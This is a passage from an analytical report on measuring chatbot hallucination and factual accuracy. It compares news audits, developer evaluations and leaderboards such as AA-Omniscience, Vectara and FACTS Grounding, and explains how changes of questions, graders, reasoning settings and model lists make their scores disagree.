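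The January 2026 figure is close to the June 2025 figure, which doesn't suggest a continuing rise. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 with the same number of chatbots and claims, but its public summary gives no rate. In an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked false claims about three quarters of the time, compared with 65% a year earlier and 75% in July 2025. That test used different questions and covered only claims from foreign governments, so it isn't a continuation of the audit series.

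As a useful baseline, NPR's reporters checked whether the relevant links on the first page of ordinary search results offered only false information. By that measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Google objected that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

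### The BBC studies and election audits

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with ordinary news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of replies, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

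An earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of replies. The fairer comparison is with the BBC's own part of the new study, where the share was 37%, according to the EBU, rather than with the 45% found across all 22 broadcasters. Gemini still had a significant issue in about half of its replies, compared with about a third for the other three.

The 14-point fall is good evidence that the products became better at answering questions about BBC news. It is weaker evidence that they made things up less often, because a significant issue can also be a missing source or an opinion presented as fact. We also can't credit the underlying models with the improvement, because developers may have changed the search systems and instructions as well. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the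 October 2025 results the following summer, so there was apparently no newer edition by then.

The evaluation company Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of eight models' replies about the 2026 US elections, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). In May, it had reported about 36% for election answers from four chatbots. The difference is not evidence of a rise, because the set of models changed, and the news agency AFP, which reported the newer figure, gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.

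IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of replies, or 10.9% counting misleading claims as well. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of replies were outdated or inaccurate. NPR reports that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, with Claude and Copilot producing three quarters of the clear errors. Adding or removing one product can therefore change an average across chatbots a lot.

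### What developers measure

Developers can test their products on real conversations, which outsiders can't see. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access measured the share of claims that contained an error and the share of replies that contained at least one error. OpenAI reports significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, particularly on the medical, legal and financial questions, but warns that the rates don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

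OpenAI says that the grader had web access but doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 Instant did. On HalluHard, search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's average hallucination rate by nearly 16 points, a larger drop than the one from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking. Unless both Instant models had the same web access, part of the reported improvement could come from search.

The user-flagged conversations can also overstate improvement. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of making an error on any prompt, and OpenAI collects the prompts on which it failed. If the same model answers them again, it will fail on only about 20% of them and appear to have improved greatly. OpenAI reduces this effect by using results from the latest versions of its older models instead of their original failures. But choosing prompts that older models failed still favors the new model, as it did with SimpleQA.

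The choice of prompts can matter even more than search. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's result of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 Thinking had a rate of 65%, also without search. A developer could truthfully publish either number, and switching from one kind of prompt to the other would change the rate far more than any improvement between generations.

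Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests without its prompts, but they can check whether an independent test shows the same trend. OpenAI's rate of major errors on everyday prompts fell by about a fifth from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking. HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, shows the same trend, with a drop of about a sixth between the same two models. The drops may be similar in size by coincidence, because OpenAI counted responses and Fan and colleagues mostly counted claims. A comparable check for GPT-5.5 Instant would require an outside test of both Instant models with the same search access and the low reasoning setting that users get.

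## Why do the sources disagree about the same models?

When a developer replaces one model with the next, one leaderboard can show a large improvement and another a decline. We can identify the cause of most of these conflicts by comparing successive models and checking where the measures diverge.

### Ten models on five measures

The table below covers ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all tested without web search.

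| Model | Short questions correct | Net score | Conditional hallucination rate | Unsupported summaries (Vectara) | Failed replies (FACTS Grounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | −14 | 87% | 2.6% (old) | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | +16 | 91% | 13.6% (new) | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% (Epoch AI) | +33 | 50% | | |
| o3 | 51.6% | −15 | 87% | 6.8% (old) | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | −8 | 82% | 1.4% (old), above 10% (new) | 30.4% |
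| GPT-5.1 | | +6 | 51% | | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | | −1 | 80% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 0 | 29% | 4.5% (old) | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 0 | 47% | above 10% (new) | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | +12 | 46% | | |

The short questions come from SimpleQA Verified. Google's own figures date from December 2025, and those for the OpenAI and Anthropic models from September 2025. The net scores and conditional rates come from version 1 of AA-Omniscience, in the early-2026 copy from Jackson and colleagues, and use each model's highest listed reasoning setting. "Old" means Vectara's original articles (August 2025) and "new" means the set that replaced them (November 2025). The last column is 100% minus the published score on the second version of FACTS Grounding (December 2025).

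Blank cells mark missing scores, which are common partly because developers publish few results of this kind. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, but most entries for safety and reliability tests, including SimpleQA, were empty.

The next table gives a verdict for each step. "No clear change" means the difference is within the margin of error, and "not comparable" means the two scores come from different versions or methods.

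| Step | Short questions | Net score | Conditional rate | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | better | better | worse | not comparable | worse |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | not comparable | better | better | | |
| o3 to GPT-5 | no clear change | better | better | better | better |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | | better | better | | worse |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | | worse | worse | | |
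| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | | no clear change | worse | not comparable | better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | | better | no clear change | | |

Only the step from o3 to GPT-5 has comparable scores on all five measures, and no two of them conflict. For three of the other steps, some measures contradict each other.

The sources disagree about the change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro for three reasons. The net score and the conditional rate are calculated from the same replies, so they conflict only because their formulas differ. The conditional rate can rise even while wrong answers become rarer. Results on short questions conflict with those on FACTS Grounding because short questions test recall, while FACTS Grounding tests the use of documents. The apparent jump on Vectara's leaderboard comes from a break in the series, so scores from before and after the break are not directly comparable.

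The sources most likely disagree about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 because the two models differ in how often they give a full answer. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.1 declined or only partly answered 30% of the questions, compared with 11% for GPT-5, and this raised its net score. The same tendency could lower its FACTS Grounding score, because evasive replies fail that test. We can't confirm this from the table, and GPT-5.1 may simply be worse at working from documents.

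Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted far more questions than Claude Sonnet 4, which explains its higher conditional rate and flat net score. FACTS Grounding measures a different ability, and the model's improvement there may be partly due to the thinking setting used for that entry.

Access to web search does not explain any of these conflicts, because the table includes only raw models. It does matter when comparing a table like this one with an audit of chatbots, or with a test such as HalluHard, where web search reversed the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

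### Do the same models do well everywhere?

A correlation summarizes how closely two leaderboards agree. It is 1 when their scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Artificial Analysis published a correlation of 0.991 for AA-Omniscience, but this compares public and private questions within that test, so it doesn't show agreement with any other leaderboard.

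Five of the models above have both SimpleQA Verified results from Google's researchers and AA-Omniscience accuracy figures. By a rough calculation, the correlation between the two is 0.96. Most of that correlation comes from Gemini 3 Pro at the top and Claude Sonnet 4 at the bottom, but we would expect a high correlation between two tests of recall. For the seven models with both a net score and a FACTS Grounding score, the correlation is only 0.18. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8, so the data don't show a relation.

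The disagreement is greater between AA-Omniscience and Vectara's new articles. Stanford HAI lists the 15 models with the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, and several also appear in the early-2026 copy from Jackson and colleagues. The table compares four of these with five models that had rates above 10% in November 2025.

| Model | Unsupported summaries | Accuracy on AA-Omniscience | Net score |
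|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.7% | 13% | −57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1% | 18% | −52 |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024) | 4.5% | 20% | −34 |
| Nova Pro | 5.1% | 17% | −48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 56% | +16 |
| Grok 4 | above 10% | 41% | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 32% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | above 10% | 41% | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | above 10% | 22% | −50 |

Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, wrote unsupported summaries about a quarter as often as Gemini 3 Pro. But it gave wrong answers to 70% of the AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Which of the two hallucinates less depends on whether the user wants a summary or a fact recalled from memory.

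The first four of these nine models were included for their good summaries, so the nine are not a random sample. The gpt-oss-120b model also does badly on both tests, so faithfulness and recall don't always trade off. Still, a reader using only Vectara's list would choose almost the opposite models from a reader using only the net scores.

### What the Stanford AI Index makes of them

Stanford HAI presents Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience side by side as two views of factuality. It says their scales are "not directly comparable" and doesn't combine them into a single trend. That seems right, but some of its interpretations of individual numbers are less reliable.

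Stanford HAI's previous report gave the top models on Vectara's leaderboard hallucination rates of 1.3% to 2.9%, and its next report gave 1.8% to 5.4%. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to a different set of models, but the larger problem is that Vectara replaced the test between the two reports. The later report still describes the test documents as CNN and Daily Mail articles, but its chart names the newer detector, HHEM-2.3, and gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a rate of 3.3%, which is the model's rate on the new articles, up from 2.9% on the old ones.

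The report gives conditional rates between 22% and 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience. It says that a lower rate implies a model knows more or is better at recognizing when it is unsure, but only the second half follows from the formula, which leaves out correct answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku has one of the lowest rates, at 26%, and Gemini 3 Flash has one of the highest, at 92%. Yet in the early-2026 copy, Haiku answered 17% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 54%.

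The chapter's summary also places the range of 22% to 94% directly before a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4%, although the two results come from different benchmarks. The GPT-4o figures come from KaBLE, which tests whether models can distinguish what a person knows from what a person merely believes.

### How to join a broken series

When a leaderboard changes its questions, its old and new scores can sometimes still form one series. To check, the tester runs several old models on both versions, subtracts each model's old score from its new one, and plots these shifts against the old scores. If the shifts are all about the same, adding that shift to the old scores makes them comparable with the new ones. If the shifts differ by more than chance would explain, no single correction works.

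Removing easy questions usually produces unequal shifts. Suppose a model has a net score of *S* on the old test, the tester removes a share *r* of the questions, and the model's net score on those questions alone is *q*. Its score on the rest is

new score = (*S* − *rq*) / (1 − *r*)

and the shift is *r*(*S* − *q*) / (1 − *r*). It depends on how much better the model did on the removed questions than on the whole test. A strong model may have got all of them right. A weak one may have missed many, since questions that are easy for the leaders are not easy for everyone, and then it has less to lose.

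Here is an invented example in which the tester removes a quarter of the questions:

| Model | Old score | Score on removed questions | New score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 20 | −20 |
| B | 10 | 90 | −17 | −27 |
| C | −30 | 40 | −53 | −23 |
| D | −50 | −20 | −60 | −10 |

The average shift is −20 points. To test whether the same shift fits every model, we can subtract the average from each model's shift, divide by that shift's standard error, square the results and add them up. If the same shift fits, the total should be close to the number of models minus one, which is 3 here. With a standard error of 2 points for each shift, the total is about 39. A total above 7.8 would occur only 5% of the time if the shift were the same for every model, so a constant doesn't fit. Adding 20 points to every new score would make model D look 10 points better than before and model B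 7 points worse, although neither had changed.

In one current example, Artificial Analysis charts net scores on versions 1 and 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Most models scored lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. The margin of error on that rise is nearly 4 points, so the true change could be zero or slightly negative, but a fall of 10 or 20 points is implausible. If the typical model fell that far, no single constant can convert scores from one version to the other. Artificial Analysis also advises against comparing the versions directly.

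The conditional rate may be less affected by this break, because removing questions that a model got right doesn't change it. Command A+ had a rate of 14% on version 1, in the August 2026 copy from Jackson and colleagues, and has the same rate on version 1.1. Fable 5.1's rate fell from about 73% to 69%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, especially since version 1.1 also has new and corrected questions.

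The average shift in F-score between SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified was only about −0.3 points, but individual shifts ranged from −4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to +2.9 for o4-mini. A correction based on the average would therefore be off by about 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 points for o4-mini, in opposite directions.

If the tester has kept the results for each question, a better method is to recalculate the old models' scores on only the questions that appear unchanged in both versions. This removes the effect of dropped, added and corrected questions without running the models again, but the smaller test has a wider margin of error.

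When no correction works, it is best to leave the break visible. In a gallery of model profiles, Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the Intelligence Index in separate fields and records "N/A" for a model that has only an old score. Epoch AI went further with its run of the test by Haas and colleagues and retired every score measured with the old prompt.

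### Changes of grader

A leaderboard's scores can also become inconsistent over time without any change to its questions or version number. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, gives AA-Omniscience net scores for three models that also appear in the early-2026 copy.

| Model | Score in the article | Score in the early-2026 copy |
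|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 4 |

All three rose by about 3 points, so here a single constant does fit, at least for strong models.

The timing narrows down the cause. On 19 February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 53%, and the early-2026 copy gives 55%. Gemini 3 Pro's conditional rate was 88% in the same announcement and 91% in the copy. The rate rose even though the model's wrong answers fell slightly, from about 41% to 40% of all questions, because its correct answers rose by about 3 points.

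A more lenient grader or corrected reference answers could have done this. The original grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Artificial Analysis (2026) was using Gemini 3 Flash Preview until it replaced that model on 6 August 2026, so the grader had already changed at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score was 33 in both the early-2026 copy and the spring copy from Jackson and colleagues, which suggests that any such change came before the early-2026 copy.

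The August update made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for AA-Omniscience and two other tests. Artificial Analysis chose it for its strong agreement with human judgment, and reported that most models moved by less than a point on the overall index. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. These changes are a poor guide to how much AA-Omniscience scores moved. Accuracy on that test has a weight of 10% in the current index, so a 5-point gain in accuracy raises the index by only half a point. If the weight was similar in August, a model's accuracy could have moved by several points while its index score moved by less than one.

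Comparing the top three models before and after the update doesn't show whether it changed scores, because the spring and August copies have entirely different top threes. The further grading upgrades that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September are easier to check. Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65% in both the August copy and the September copy from Jackson and colleagues, so these upgrades probably had little effect on AA-Omniscience.

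Luna also graded Claude Fable 5.1 both times, in September and on version 1.1, so a change of grader can't explain why that model's score rose when most others fell.

### One name, several settings

A model's reasoning setting can matter more than its generation. These results all come from the early-2026 copy from Jackson and colleagues. The wrong answers and net scores were calculated from the published accuracy and conditional rate.

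| Model | Reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 28% | 62% | −34 |
| | low | 37% | 47% | −10 |
| | medium | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| | high | 41% | 49% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | none | 29% | 64% | −35 |
| | high | 38% | 32% | +6 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 29% | 43% | −14 |
| | medium | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| | extra high | 44% | 45% | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low | 47% | 45% | +2 |
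| | high | 56% | 40% | +16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 45% | 42% | +3 |
| | maximum | 46% | 33% | +14 |

The two settings of GPT-5.1 are about 41 points apart, which is slightly more than the leading net score rose between November 2025 and September 2026, from 4.8 to 44.

The reasoning setting can change whether a new model scores better or worse than the one before it. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the net score fell by about 7 points at the highest settings but rose by about 21 with reasoning switched off. Both comparisons are correct. The release looks like a step backwards in the first table, but it was a big improvement for customers who run the models without reasoning, perhaps to save money.

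More reasoning also affects models differently. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose only 1 point, but its rate of wrong answers fell 9 points, so the model mainly declined to answer more of the questions it would have missed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose 9 points. For GPT-5, nearly all of the benefit came from the first increase in reasoning, from minimal to low.

Matching the names of settings isn't always enough. GPT-5.1 has no "extra high" entry to compare with GPT-5.2's, and "high" may stand for different amounts of computation in two models. Artificial Analysis publishes the token count and cost of each run, so readers can compare models at a similar cost instead.

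A model's score can also depend on its fallback model. The August copy lists Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", and a later entry with a different fallback could score differently even if Fable 5 hadn't changed.

### Which models are in the table

Leaderboards usually show the models that are of interest now. Someone who saves the best score every few months and joins the points gets a line made up of different kinds of models. The lowest conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows how badly this can go wrong:

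| Date | Model with the lowest rate | Lowest rate | Rate of the model with the best net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 48% (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| Early 2026 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 25% | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Spring 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 17% | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| August 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B | 1% | about 63% (Claude Fable 5) |
| October 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

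(The early-2026 row leaves out the two spurious zeros for older Claude models. The spring rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is carried over from the early-2026 copy, since its net score was the same.)

From November to August, the lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% to 1%, while the rate for whichever model was most reliable by net score rose from 48% to about 63%. The lowest rate mostly depends on which developer has released the model most inclined to decline to answer, and by August that was a model with about a billion parameters. Neither trend follows a single family of models.

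In September, the small models MiniCPM5-1B, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B had rates of 1%, 12% and 13%. None of them was among the three lowest in October, even though Command A+ took third place with 14%. Either their rates rose on the new questions or Artificial Analysis hadn't run them on version 1.1. The second is quite possible, because its comparison of public and private questions at launch covered 86 models, while the early-2026 accuracy data had more than 200 entries.

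Old models also disappear from the data. Claude 4.1 Opus led the table at launch but was missing from the early 2026 copy of the accuracy and hallucination data, so a reader starting from that copy would have had no baseline for Anthropic's later Opus models.

Averages have the same weakness. If a table contains two models with rates of 80% and 50%, the average is 65%. Adding a small model with a rate of 5% lowers the average to 45%, and then retiring the 80% model lowers it to about 28%, even though no model has improved.

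A fixed list of models avoids this if each model is compared only with its own successor and retired models stay on the list. For a line of best scores, requiring a minimum accuracy would at least exclude models that answer very few questions. No model met a 50% minimum in November 2025. In the early-2026 copy, the lowest hallucination rate among qualifying models was 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in October it was 11%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A series break separates these two results, but both are for large Google models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.
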